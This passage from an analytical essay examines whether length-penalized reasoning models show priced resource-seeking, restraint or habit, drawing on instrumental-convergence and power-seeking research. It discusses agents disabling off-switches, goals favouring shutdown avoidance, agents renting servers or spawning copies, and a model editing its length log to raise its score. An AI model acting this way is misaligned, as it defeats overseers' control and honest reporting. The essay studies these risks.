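The table shows the best number of tokens for three problems. The easy one has *a* = 0.99 and *τ* = 0.3, so the model gets most of the way to near-certainty within a few hundred tokens. The hard one has *a* = 0.7 and *τ* = 4, and the hopeless one has *a* = 0.02 and *τ* = 8. In the base case, a right answer earns 1 and every thousand tokens subtracts 0.02, as the penalty used by He and colleagues would with a maximum length of 50,000 tokens. The other three cases use a higher reward for a right answer, a larger penalty per token, and a correct-only penalty, which applies to length only when the answer is right.

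| Problem | *V* = 1, *λ* = 0.02 | *V* = 10, *λ* = 0.02 | *V* = 1, *λ* = 0.2 | Correct-only penalty, *V* = 1, *λ* = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1,500 | 2,200 | 840 | 1,500 |
| Hard | 8,700 | 17,900 | 0 | 9,600 |
| Hopeless | 0 | 1,800 | 0 | 13,700 |

In the basic case, the hard problem gets 5.7 times as many tokens as the easy one. This is close to ALP's ratio of 5.35 only by coincidence, since other values of *a* and *τ* would give other ratios. The example shows that a model can produce the familiar pattern by maximizing expected reward, with no limit on its resource use beyond the price.

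The model can also stop well short of the best answer it could give. On the hard problem, it stops at 8,700 tokens with a 62% chance of success, although unlimited tokens would raise that to 70%. It stops because each further token's price would exceed its expected benefit. Someone who saw only the eight-percentage-point gap might mistake this for restraint.

The hopeless problem gets no tokens because the first thousand would raise the chance of success by about 0.24 percentage points. That gain is worth 0.0024, less than the 0.02 the tokens cost. When a right answer is worth ten times as much, a short attempt becomes worthwhile, even though it succeeds only about 0.4% of the time.

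The correct-only penalty gives a very different result. Since a wrong answer earns nothing at any length, the expected reward is

$$p(n)(1 - \lambda n)$$

The ceiling *a* multiplies the whole expression, so it doesn't affect the best length. If *τ* is the same, a problem the model can solve 2% of the time gets as many tokens as one it can solve 90% of the time. In the example, the hopeless problem now gets 13,700 tokens, more than either of the others. The length penalty subtracts only about 0.0045 on average, because it applies only to correct answers, which are fewer than 2% of attempts. If it applied to wrong answers too, it would subtract 0.27.

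The logarithmic reward that De Sabbata and colleagues used can have a similar effect. It measures the benefit of reasoning by the change in the logarithm of the correct answer's probability, so it rewards an increase from 1% to 2% as much as one from 50% to 100%. Whether long reasoning on a hopeless problem counts as waste therefore depends on how the reward treats wrong answers, and this matters for any test of how trained models handle such problems.

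### Predictions

If a length penalty applies to every attempt, a model that balances its chance of success against the penalty should use more tokens as problems get harder, up to a point, and then fewer. In the example, with the ceiling held at 0.7, the best number of tokens rises as the problem becomes slower to solve, peaks at about 12,900 when *τ* is about 12.9, and then falls to zero when *τ* is 35. There is no reason to expect such a decline if the penalty applies only to correct answers.

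A higher payoff should make the model spend more tokens and attempt harder problems. A higher price should do the opposite, with the largest cuts on problems where progress is slow. In the example, doubling the price cuts token use by about 210 (14%) on the easy problem and 2,800 (32%) on the hard one. At ten times the original price, the model still spends 840 tokens on the easy problem but abandons the hard one, so it no longer spends more on harder problems.

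Arora and Zanette's results seem to contradict the prediction about price, because their penalty cut token use much more on grade-school problems than on the 2024 AIME. But they compared a penalized model with an unpenalized one. Much of what the unpenalized model wrote on the easy problems probably brought almost no benefit, so even a small penalty could remove it. Comparing two penalties of different strengths would be a better test, ideally with both strong enough to remove the obvious waste.

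In the example, each tenfold cut in the price of tokens adds about 9,200 tokens on the hard problem and 690 on the easy one, with no upper limit. Bostrom expects resource acquisition to grow in the same way, on a much larger scale, if its cost keeps falling. On this reading, a model's thrift depends on the price and would weaken if the price fell.

These predictions apply to a model that has learned to respond to payoffs and prices in general. Training usually gives a model little chance to learn this, because a right answer always earns the same reward and the penalty formula stays fixed. The model also has to guess, from the question and its progress so far, how much further reasoning will help. If a model failed to respond to a new price in the prompt, that would be evidence against a general disposition to weigh costs and benefits, but the model might still have learned a good spending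 rule for the one price it was trained on.

### Using tokens and acquiring resources

Many people who accept instrumental convergence would still object that using a resource within one answer is different from acquiring a stock of it. The agents in Omohundro's work try to get resources early so that they can use them for longer and keep them from others. They search for new supplies and may take what other agents have. Little of this applies to reasoning tokens, which a model can't keep and doesn't take from a rival. In Turner and colleagues' terms, the model has no more options after a long answer than after a short one. On this view, the worked example describes a sensible way to use computation and has no bearing on whether AI systems will seek power.

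A defender of the priced resource-seeking view can reply that agents acquire resources by the same rule they use to spend them, since they build up a stock in order to spend it later. A model that can only write an answer cannot store resources, so its failure to do so is weak evidence of what it would do if it could. If an AI agent that can rent servers or start other programs applied the same rule, it would obtain more computation whenever the expected benefit outweighed the drawbacks, and it might count only the drawbacks that its training had penalized.

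This reply depends on a condition that may not hold. A length penalty trains a model to decide when to stop writing, and a model could do that very well without applying the same comparison to renting a server. The reply does show that token use can be instrumental without involving a stock. Connecting token use with the acquisition that worried Omohundro and Bostrom would require an experiment that gives models a way to obtain more computation than they already have, varies its price, and tests whether they take it when the benefit exceeds the price.

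## The case that the pattern shows restraint

Models trained with a length penalty often stop with most of their token allowance unused. On the MATH-500 problems that it solved more than 80% of the time, the ALP model wrote about 500 tokens of the 4,096 allowed. Xiang and colleagues' prompt contained only the problem and an instruction to think step by step and put the final answer in a box, with no request to be brief. The penalty applied only in training, so the model had no reward to lose by writing more during the test. Its demand for tokens on these problems has a limit, whereas Bostrom's paperclip maker can always find another check worth making.

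### Bounded demand

Giving an agent a goal it can fully achieve doesn't guarantee that it will limit its use of resources. Arbital's *Mild optimization* illustrates this point, which comes from Bostrom, with an AI system whose goal is just one pink car. The system can never be certain of success, so if using more energy always slightly improves its chances, the best plan uses all the energy there is. A reward for correctness alone has the same form.

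Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* reserves "task" for a goal that a system can achieve as fully as possible within a bounded space, using limited time and effort. Its counterexample is the broomstick in Disney's "sorcerer's apprentice", which is told to fill a cauldron and keeps adding water until the workshop floods. A length penalty makes a mathematics problem more like a task in this sense. Suppose another 500-token check would raise the chance of a right answer from 0.999 to 0.9999. The check would add 0.0009 to the expected reward, but a penalty of 0.0001 per token would subtract 0.05, so the model would get a higher expected reward by stopping.

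A model engaged in priced spending stops for exactly this reason, so stopping once a problem is solved can't distinguish restraint from priced spending.

### Economy as part of the reward

Instrumental convergence is about seeking resources as a means to something else, and a model under a length penalty has no other use for the tokens it saves. A short correct answer scores higher than a long one. Someone who sees the pattern as restraint can therefore argue that using few tokens is part of what training rewards, rather than only a means to it.

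*The Optimality of Satisficing Solutions* (2013) describes three kinds of problem-solver. The first has limited resources, like a model under a token cap. The second has unlimited resources and is indifferent to how much it uses, much like a model that earns the same reward whether it solves 2 + 3 once or thirteen times. The third also has unlimited resources but, other things being equal, prefers solutions that use less. On the restraint reading, a length penalty turns the second kind into the third.

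But a preference for using fewer tokens works just like a price if it trades tokens against accuracy at a fixed rate. The model should still use more tokens whenever the expected gain outweighs the penalty, whether or not we call the penalty part of the goal. A preference that applies only when other things are equal is even weaker, since any improvement in accuracy would override it.

The argument also assumes too quickly that the training reward shows what the model values. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that rewards guide a training system and are not in general a source of value for the agent it produces. He cites DeepMind's work on agents that play several Atari games. Researchers had to adjust the scores from different games to provide useful training signals, because they could not simply add them up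 as if they measured value on one scale. A length penalty likewise shows which responses training favored, but not whether the model came to prefer economy.

### The habits that training weakened

Training also changed how the ALP model worked, which could mean that it had learned to reason more economically. Xiang and colleagues sampled 500 problems from their three test sets and compared five responses to each from DeepScaleR with five from the ALP model. They counted repeated calculations, repeated questions and repeated phrases of five or more words, and searched for keywords they associated with six other behaviors.

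The last column shows roughly what each count would have been if it had fallen to 49% of its earlier level, as length did.

| Behavior | Typical markers | Before ALP | After ALP | In proportion to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Repeated phrases, calculations or questions | 269.3 | 125.9 | 132.0 |
| Exploration | "suppose", "what if" | 82.9 | 43.2 | 40.6 |
| Conclusion | "therefore", "thus" | 36.6 | 17.0 | 17.9 |
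| Backtracking | "wait", "actually" | 34.9 | 13.3 | 17.1 |
| Planning | "first", "next" | 24.0 | 10.8 | 11.8 |
| Problem setup | "given that", "we have" | 17.1 | 7.9 | 8.4 |
| Checking | "check", "verify" | 7.1 | 2.4 | 3.5 |

Xiang and colleagues take the drop in repetition as evidence that ALP eliminates redundant work. But the repetition count after training was only slightly lower than one would expect from the shorter responses alone. A longer text also has more earlier phrases to repeat, so repetition would probably fall faster than length even if the model shortened its responses at random.

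Backtracking and checking fell by clearly more than length did. The paper overstates the change in backtracking by calling it "near-complete elimination", since the count remained at 38% of its earlier level. Some of the backtracking and checking that was cut was probably waste. Chen and colleagues found that when a response contained a correct answer, the first solution was usually correct. Xiang and colleagues add that a check can lead a model to abandon its whole approach and start again. Restarting wastes many tokens if the approach was sound, but it can lead to a correct answer if the approach was wrong.

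The model may therefore have dropped useful checks as well as unnecessary ones. DeepScaleR's accuracy on MATH-500 hardly changed, which suggests that most of the missing checks were unnecessary there. The paper reports only overall averages, and we would need separate counts for easy and hard problems and for right and wrong answers to tell whether the model kept the useful checks. A model can also check its work without writing the word "check".

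None of this favors restraint over priced resource-seeking, because a model that weighed the benefit of each check against the length penalty would also drop its least useful checks first. Evidence that ALP had removed checks whose benefit exceeded the penalty would better support restraint, which requires giving up a net gain, though the model might instead have misjudged the benefit of checking.

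### Bounded tasks

In his wider argument, Drexler accepts that many goals would give an agent reason to acquire resources, but he thinks all of them are indefinite in scope and duration. Google's translation system, for example, has no goal beyond translating a given sentence. However intelligent it became, gathering resources for the long term would only waste effort. Slides from one of Drexler's talks, which the Future of Life Institute (2019) published, list "Resources, autonomy" as the default goals in the older picture of AI agents and "Task completion" as the default goal of AI services.

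Drexler also disputes that stronger optimization always makes a system more dangerous. If an objective is limited in space, time and scope, and penalizes resource use and effects outside the task, he expects stronger optimization to make the system safer. A race car can't carry many passengers, because its designers left out whatever would slow it down. Similarly, strong pressure to save computation should remove a system's capacity for modeling and planning that don't help with its task. He writes that such systems will have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". The objective's penalty for using computation doesn't have to match the economic cost, so developers can set it higher to shape the system.

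Length penalties fit Drexler's description well, though he wasn't writing about them. A mathematics problem ends with an answer, and the penalty lowers the model's reward as it uses more computation to reach that answer.

A narrow subject alone doesn't make a goal bounded, though. Drexler recalls Marvin Minsky's remark that a system trying to play the best possible game of chess could benefit from converting all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) repeats another of Minsky's examples, in which a system turns the whole planet into computing resources to improve its chance of proving a mathematical conjecture. The second example is uncomfortably close to what reasoning models do, except that they work under limits on time and resources and face a price for what they use.

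Drexler therefore gives a reason to expect a model to use few resources where more would bring no net benefit, but no reason to expect it to turn down resources that would bring a net benefit to its task. His argument may support safety, but it doesn't establish restraint in the strict sense. He also warns that reinforcement learning remains dangerous with the wrong objective. A system with internet access and the goal of maximizing the flow of money into certain accounts might crash a power grid to profit from a bet on falling share prices.

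### Mild optimization and low impact

Research on mild optimization aims at something closer to restraint. Arbital uses the term for a system that, when asked to paint one car pink, paints one car and stops because the result is good enough. A simple version could adopt any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.95. This permits it to stop early but doesn't require it to, since a plan with a 0.99999999 chance of success also passes. Jessica Taylor's "quantilizer" instead aims for a random outcome from, say, the best 1% of those it expects, without trying to narrow the result further.

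*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) describes an agent that tries to bring the expected totals of several measures within a target range, and uses performance and safety criteria to choose among the ways of doing so. It never combines the measures into a single score. A reasoning model built like this might aim for a 70% to 75% chance of a right answer and stop there even when using more tokens had little downside. A length penalty, by contrast, combines correctness and length into one number that training is meant to raise. If a model trained this way did stop at "good enough", that would be a side effect of training.

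Such a limit may be worth having even when it sacrifices a net gain, because the reward that measures the gain may be wrong. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that developers can't translate their intentions perfectly into a formal objective. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good guide once people or systems optimize for it too hard, and the paper maintains that nobody can locate that point in advance. It concludes that developers need a principled limit on how far they optimize general-purpose AI. That limit applies to training, however, and wouldn't necessarily make a model use fewer tokens.

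Low-impact research tries to limit a system's effects on the world. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, argue that many goals that would be unsafe for a very powerful system become safe if its impact stays low. The main difficulties they see are defining low impact and leaving the system enough impact to be useful. They suggest making specific exceptions for effects that people want. The review *Low impact agency* (2023) still found many theoretical and practical problems with the definition alone.

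Low impact doesn't imply mildness either. According to Arbital, a system might try as hard as it can to push its impact towards zero, with strange results. Sheng and colleagues saw a small version of this problem when their reward for brevity pushed response length towards zero.

### Charging for use and charging for capacity

Turner's method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), penalizes an agent for changing what it would be able to achieve. Designers don't need to list every harmful side effect. They give the agent a main goal and a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. For each auxiliary goal $R_i$, $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ measures how much reward the agent could collect in future if it took action *a* in situation *s* and then pursued that goal as well as possible. AUP compares this with doing nothing, written ∅:

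$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \left|Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\right|$$

AUP divides this penalty by a scale and subtracts the result from the reward for the main goal:

$$\text{reward} = \text{main reward} - \lambda \times \frac{\text{penalty}}{\text{scale}}$$

Here *λ* sets how strong the penalty is, and the scale is usually the total that the agent could achieve on the auxiliary goals after doing nothing. Suppose that total is 8, with 5 from one auxiliary goal and 3 from another. An action that raises the 5 to 8 changes the agent's ability by 3 out of that total of 8. With *λ* at 0.67, Turner's default, the action lowers the reward by about 0.25. An action that reduces the 5 to 2 brings the same penalty.

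Turner's penalty covers gains as well as losses because an agent that expects people to switch it off could achieve more by disabling the switch. If the penalty covered only losses, the agent could do this without being penalized.

Turner tested AUP in five small grid worlds. An ordinary learning agent pushed a crate into a corner where it became stuck, bumped into a person, and disabled its off-switch. An AUP agent that planned several steps ahead avoided all the side effects he tested for, but a version that counted only losses disabled the switch. The agent's behavior also depended on the point of comparison. When Turner compared each outcome with what would have happened if the agent had never acted, the agent rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, collected its reward, and put the vase back to break.

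AUP still penalizes side effects rather than forbidding them. In the crate test, side effects began to return at small values of *λ*. In tests where the agent earned 1 for reaching its goal, it never reached the goal when *λ* was above 1, because the penalty was larger than the reward.

AUP and a length penalty penalize different things, and may rank the same two actions in opposite order. If an AI agent writes 10,000 tokens on a proof and then stops, the length penalty is large, although the agent can do no more than it could before. If the agent instead writes a 30-token command to rent a hundred servers, the length penalty is tiny, but AUP would penalize the large increase in what the agent can do.

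This difference matters because extra capacity is useful whenever it is free. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a formal version. Let $\Pi_1$ be the set of plans open to an agent, and let $\Pi_2$ contain all of these plans and possibly others. If the original plans keep their value and cost nothing extra, then

$$\sup_{\pi \in \Pi_2} V(\pi) \geq \sup_{\pi \in \Pi_1} V(\pi)$$

The best value the agent can attain or approach with the larger set is at least as high as with the smaller one, since it can ignore the additions. According to the paper, acquiring resources in practice takes time and may provoke responses that make them less valuable. These drawbacks could make acquisition a bad idea, but a length penalty adds only a deduction from reward for the tokens the agent writes along the way.

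A length penalty could encourage an agent to acquire capacity. The agent can save tokens by handing a problem to another program if the penalty doesn't count that program's work. Drexler expects that a system under pressure to save resources will rely on an efficient outside tool instead of developing the same ability itself. He sees this as an advantage because developers can tell when the system uses the tool. Arbital describes a more troubling possibility, in which a system that tries to avoid excessive effort builds a second system that optimizes as hard as it can, because this is the easier way to finish the job.

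### Evidence that would show restraint

A limit that holds when the payoff rises would be good evidence of restraint. In the worked example, a tenfold rise in the payoff roughly doubled the best length on the hard problem. If a model recognized the higher payoff and could benefit from more tokens, but still stopped near its old length, it would not be following the priced-spending rule.

The case for restraint would also be stronger if a model kept saving tokens after developers removed the penalty. The ALP model saved tokens in tests with no penalty, but its parameters were fixed and nothing in the prompt indicated that the penalty was gone. Training it further on correctness alone would be more informative. If the model still wrote short answers where its longer attempts were more often right, even after enough training to change that behavior, its saving would no longer depend on the penalty.

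### Restraint through incentives

A developer might reply that safety doesn't require this kind of restraint, where the model has a limit of its own. If a model uses less computation when the price is higher, and developers control the price, they can keep its use as low as they like. Drexler's suggestion that developers choose the cost of computation to shape a system relies on the same idea.

This reply assumes that the price stays in force, which an unchanged reward formula does not guarantee. The payoff must stay small enough for the price to matter, and the price must apply to every resource the system can obtain, including other programs and rented servers. The system must also be unable to lower the price or find a way around it. Later training must not undo the price's effect, as it could if a company took a model that had learned to save tokens and trained it on long software projects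 with a reward only for success.

Developers can meet these conditions fairly easily for a model that only answers mathematics problems, because a token cap will stop it if the length penalty fails. This would be much harder for an agent with tools, money and access to other computers. A limit on resource use that held regardless of any penalty would be most valuable in such an agent, but length-penalty experiments on mathematics problems give no direct evidence that the agent would have one.

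## The case that the pattern shows no drive of either kind

A model could use few tokens on easy problems and many on hard ones without weighing the benefits of more tokens against the drawbacks or keeping to a limit. Perhaps training only made short text more likely after some questions and long text more likely after others.

The way training works makes it plausible that the pattern shows no drive of either kind. Software scores an attempt and subtracts the length penalty only after the model has finished writing. The model never receives the score as input and keeps no balance of tokens. Under ALP, the penalty per token depends on the solve rate for a group of attempts, so nobody could calculate it until the whole group had finished.

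### A habit that looks like a calculation

A model could stop as soon as two of its solutions agree. On an easy problem, each solution might take 150 tokens and be right 98% of the time. On a hard one, each might take 1,500 tokens and be right half the time. If wrong solutions never agree with each other, the model would need on average about two solutions to the easy problem and four to the hard one. It would therefore use about 310 tokens on the easy problem and 6,000 on the hard one, although its rule includes no price, payoff or estimate of difficulty.

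A habit of this kind would explain why DeepSeek-R1 wrote more on harder problems without any length penalty, but it would not explain everything that ALP changed. If training taught the model to stop after two matching solutions instead of three, its tokens would fall by a third on easy and hard problems alike. Xiang and colleagues' models cut tokens by a larger percentage on MATH-500 than on AIME, so training probably also changed how much they checked different kinds of problem.

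Stopping when two solutions agree is also a sensible way to save computation, since a third would rarely change the answer. It is a habit because it stays the same when the stakes change. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) draw on psychology to distinguish goal-directed behavior, which selects actions for their outcomes, from habitual behavior, which is automatic and relatively insensitive to the value of the goal.

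### From reward to motive

Like Drexler, Turner argues in his essay *Reward is not the optimization target* against the kind of reasoning that would conclude a model must care about a length penalty just because it was trained with one. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it earns a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. He doesn't expect deep reinforcement learning to produce agents that value reward primarily and for its own sake. In his account, reward only strengthens some of the computations in a network.

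He limits the argument to policy-gradient methods that don't learn a model of the environment, such as PPO and REINFORCE. GRPO belongs to the same family, so the argument applies to most of the length-penalty experiments.

The models' high scores in the experiments on mathematics problems don't show that they care about the score, because they never had the chance to edit the log in which the training software records the length of their answers. Given that chance, a model that cared about its score could write as much as it liked and then lower the recorded length, while a model with only a habit of brevity would write a short answer and leave the log alone.

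*Two notions of a goal*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, separates the target states that guide an agent's actions from the success metrics that guide its learning. After training, only the targets affect what the agent does. A length penalty is a success metric, and a model trained with one may or may not have acquired short answers as a target.

The gap between reward and motive doesn't show that the model has no motive. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad similarly distinguishes the function that training rewards from any function that a system learns to optimize internally. He notes that sophisticated systems may need complex internal processes to do well even on a simple training task. A model could therefore have learned to compare the benefit of more reasoning with something like a price, but establishing this would take evidence about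 the model, not just its reward formula.

### Tokens as actions

Calling reasoning tokens a resource may also mislead. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, an agent's resources at each step are those it left unspent plus any that its actions produced. But a reasoning model can't carry saved tokens over to the next problem, and writing a token never produces further tokens. A chain of reasoning therefore can't be what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a "cheap lunch", which returns what it uses and yields something extra.

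A token is better described as an action the model takes. Under a token cap, each token the model writes leaves it fewer to write later, so a model that tried to keep tokens in reserve would write short answers.

An intermediate result the model writes is like a possession for a while, because it stays in the text and later steps can build on it, but the model normally starts the next problem without it. An agent with one token budget for a whole project would be different. Tokens it saved early would remain available later, so saving them could itself be a way of accumulating a resource.

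### Doubts about the thesis itself

Even where a resource can accumulate, philosophers disagree about how strongly instrumental convergence predicts that an agent will seek it. Gallow divides Bostrom's thesis into the claim that resources would be useful to an agent and the claim that it would be rational for the agent to pursue them. The second doesn't follow from the first, because pursuit takes time and may fail. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his ends, but he doesn't try to become one. An agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to hoard resources first, because that would delay the delivery.

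Gallow then supposes that we know nothing about an agent's desires and treats them as a random draw from all possible desires. For any two acts with different expected consequences, infinitely many desires favor the first and infinitely many favor the second, so he asks whether randomly drawn desires favor one kind of act more often. Besides the bias towards leaving less up to chance, he finds biases towards preserving one's desires and towards having more choices later, but none towards acquiring resources. In a comment on a draft of the paper, Gallow says that random desires are more likely to favor plans for seeking power because there are more of them, but less likely to because they are less predictable, and that he has no idea which bias is stronger.

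Gallow argues that calling resource-gathering easy for a superintelligent system, as an objector might, assumes something about the system's desires, because it means that the task involves little the system doesn't want. With a length penalty, we know what training penalized, but Turner's argument leaves open whether the model itself wants to avoid long outputs.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that agents usually have several goals. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. To argue that AI will disempower humanity, one must show that agents will pursue power to a catastrophic degree, not just that they will pursue it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to this point, and compare such agents to states that seek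 power without destroying every competitor. They think exactly how strong convergence arguments are is still under investigation.

Thorstad also objects to the method behind Turner and colleagues' theorems, which is to count how many reward functions favor keeping options open. He imagines replacing the single state in which an agent is switched off with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favor entering it. So either designers can make agents safe by giving them access to Dreamland, or we can learn little about what a sophisticated agent will do from the number of states available to it.

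Reasoning tokens give a similar example. At any point in an answer, stopping leads to one finished text, while continuing could lead to an enormous number of others. If each finished text had a random reward, continuing could almost always lead to a better one, so someone counting reward functions would predict that a model should hardly ever stop. Models trained with a length penalty do stop, because developers did not choose the reward at random. Thorstad makes the same general point about the theorems, which assume almost nothing about designers' judgment.

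### When convergence predicts behavior

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the thesis. He assumes an agent that maximizes expected utility and has randomly generated preferences over a finite set of outcomes. Its power in a situation depends on which probability distributions over those outcomes it can bring about. If one situation offers every distribution available in another, and more, the agent is more likely to choose the first. If the first expands the agent's abilities in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Tarsney suggests that acquiring computing power, money or energy may be like this, though he admits this idealizes how useful such resources are. Free information can't reduce an agent's options either, which is why thinking would be attractive if it were free.

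Most real choices give up some options to gain others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. In a version of his example with four possible outcomes, the first situation lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the rest at 1/6 each. An agent that assigns a utility of 1 to three outcomes and 0 to the fourth prefers the first situation, where its expected utility is 1 rather than 5/6. If it assigns 1 to only one outcome and 0 to the rest, it prefers the second, where its expected utility is 1/2 rather than 1/3.

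A reasoning model penalized for length also faces a trade-off. If length matters, a right answer after 500 tokens is a different outcome from a right answer after 1,000. The model gives up the shorter answer if it continues past 500 tokens, and any improvement from further work if it stops. Neither choice offers all the options of the other, so Tarsney's two strongest results don't apply. Under a looser measure of power, which treats relabeled outcomes as equivalent, a random agent can be at least as likely to continue as to stop. But we can infer little from that about a model whose developers trained it to be brief.

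Tarsney thinks convergence is more predictive for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, since being able to bring about almost any outcome is attractive under almost any preferences. Writing a longer answer to a mathematics problem doesn't give a model that kind of power.

### How fully language models pursue a given goal

Everitt and colleagues tested how far language models actually use their abilities towards a goal that someone gives them. They compare a model's performance with what it could achieve by using its abilities fully:

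$$\text{goal-directedness} = \frac{\text{actual} - \text{random}}{\text{best possible with its abilities} - \text{random}}$$

If random choices would produce a tower 15 cm high, full use of the model's abilities would produce one 18 cm high, and the model builds one 16.5 cm high, its score is 0.5. A model with limited ability can still score 1 by using all of it.

The models worked in a simulated world with three to five blocks, each 5 to 10 cm high. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. To test how well a model could measure, the researchers separately asked it to estimate the height of a single block. They then simulated the towers it would have built with that accuracy.

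In a second task, the model received the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers as equal in height as possible. In a third, it had to build those towers while some of its actions went wrong and irrelevant Wikipedia text sometimes interrupted it. The last task combined all of this with measuring the blocks.

In March and April 2025, the researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, including Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most fell short of full goal-directedness on at least some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each only once and built a poor pair of towers. The length of the text the models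 had to work with didn't explain the drop in performance.

The models stopped measuring even though more measurements would have helped and the task didn't penalize them. This is evidence against a general drive to gather useful information, but it doesn't show why they stopped. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to limit the length of their output and finish promptly, which could conflict with careful measuring. The models may have been weighing the benefit of more output against a learned penalty for length, following a limit, or moving on to the next step out of habit.

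Gemini 2.0 Flash did somewhat better at the measuring task when the researchers told it to "really go for it", and worse when they told it that its answer didn't matter. A completely fixed habit would not have changed, although a model may also have learned from human text that discouraging instructions precede poor work. On the other hand, some models, especially weaker ones, got stuck repeating the same measurement, so a high count could come from a loop instead of persistence. The researchers accept that counting measurements can't separate habitual from deliberate behavior.

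Developers have since released much more capable models, and the paper has no systematic results for reasoning models, which often invented the environment's replies. A later study, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), examined both the behavior and the internal activity of a language model agent that had to reach a goal in a two-dimensional grid. The researchers used probes, which are small programs trained to extract information from a network's activity, and found a rough map of the positions of the agent and the goal. The agent's actions were broadly consistent with this map. As the agent reasoned, its internal activity shifted from information about space towards the choice of the next action.

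Although the grid experiment didn't involve a length penalty, it shows that a model may represent a goal and a plan that its behavior doesn't reveal. Token counts alone therefore can't establish that a model only has a habit. Researchers could use similar probes to look for a model's estimate of how much further reasoning would help, then alter that estimate to see whether the model stops earlier or later.

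### Means without planning

Instrumental convergence can be a claim about what an agent with a given goal ought rationally to do, which Gallow and Tarsney analyze, or a prediction that many different systems will in fact gather or use the same things. A model can use more computation because training reinforced long answers, even if it has no goal and no reason to do so. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew longer in this way, although its reward had no term for length.

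A defender of instrumental convergence can accept nearly everything in the habit explanation. Arbital says that an agent sees getting more computing power as a useful strategy only if it understands that it is a program and that it would achieve more with more computing resources. But training could reinforce whatever behavior came with more computing power, even in an agent without that understanding. Current language models can describe themselves as programs that run on computers, though this doesn't show that the knowledge affects when they stop writing.

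Selection can also turn a means into something an agent pursues for its own sake. Arbital's example is human curiosity. Information helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but evolution gave people a separate drive to learn, which doesn't depend on calculating its effect on offspring. Thorstad describes an artificial case in which researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

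Arbital contrasts such drives with the behavior of a strong chess program. The program will sacrifice a pawn as soon as this improves its chance of checkmate, even though it usually protects its pawns and an observer might think it has a drive to do so. A system that treats something purely as a means gives it up when it stops helping, while a habit or a separate drive may continue. If a reasoning model keeps checking an answer that is already certain, or stops early where more work would clearly help, it behaves more like the key collector than the chess program.

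### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to extend the theory of power-seeking to trained agents. They accept that an agent may not learn to optimize its training reward, and consider all the goals that would produce the same behavior in training. In the video game CoinRun, for example, researchers always placed the coin at the end of the level during training, so an agent would have behaved the same whether its goal was to get the coin or to reach the end. When the researchers moved the coin, the trained agent went to the end instead of to the coin.

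Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. For any goal that makes shutting down the best choice, they swap the reward for being shut down with the reward for another state that the agent could visit repeatedly. Neither state occurred in training, so the altered goal fits the training equally well. But the agent now does better by carrying on, because it can collect the larger reward repeatedly. If there are *n* suitable states, each goal that favors shutdown has *n* counterparts that favor avoiding it. At least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals then favor avoiding shutdown, which is 90% when *n* is 9.

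Krakovna and Kramar list the assumptions the result depends on. The agent must learn a goal, and training must pick that goal at random from those that fit. The agent must value future rewards almost as much as immediate ones, and rewards can't be negative. The numbers of states and actions must be finite, and the new situation must not lead back to any state that occurred in training.

Under the habit explanation, the first assumption is false for reasoning models. Thorstad's objection to counting reward functions applies to the second, since training may make some goals much more likely than others. The theorem also doesn't cover when to stop writing a single answer, because the text only gets longer and the model can never return to an earlier state to collect its reward again.

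Their idea of goals that fit the training is still useful here, because priced resource-seeking, restraint and a habit with no goal behind it could all produce the same answers on every training problem. The answers would differ only in situations that training didn't cover.

A habit could cause problems of its own in an agent that can obtain computation. An agent trained on software projects where starting extra copies of itself raises its score could learn to start them without understanding why they help, and keep doing so on tasks where they are useless. But if its developers blocked it from starting copies, it would be less likely than a planning agent to find a new way of getting computation.

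## How much of the pattern is written into the penalty

A model that uses five times as many tokens on hard problems as on easy ones may be responding to the larger benefit of reasoning on hard problems, but we can infer this only if the penalty per token is the same on every problem. In most length-penalty experiments the penalty per token varies between problems, so the model may instead be using more tokens on hard problems because they are penalized less there.

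Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) point out in *CODA* that, under the stopping rule for reasoning with a token penalty, giving hard questions more tokens is equivalent to lowering their penalty per token. In the earlier worked example, the best plan used 5.7 times as many tokens on the hard problem as on the easy one, with a penalty of 0.02 per thousand tokens. If the penalty fell to 0.004 on the hard problem alone, the ratio would rise to about 10, although reasoning would help no more than before.

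The nominal price is the penalty per token in the reward formula. The effective price is the pressure per token that remains after the training algorithm rescales the rewards. Both can vary between problems.

### Lower prices on harder problems

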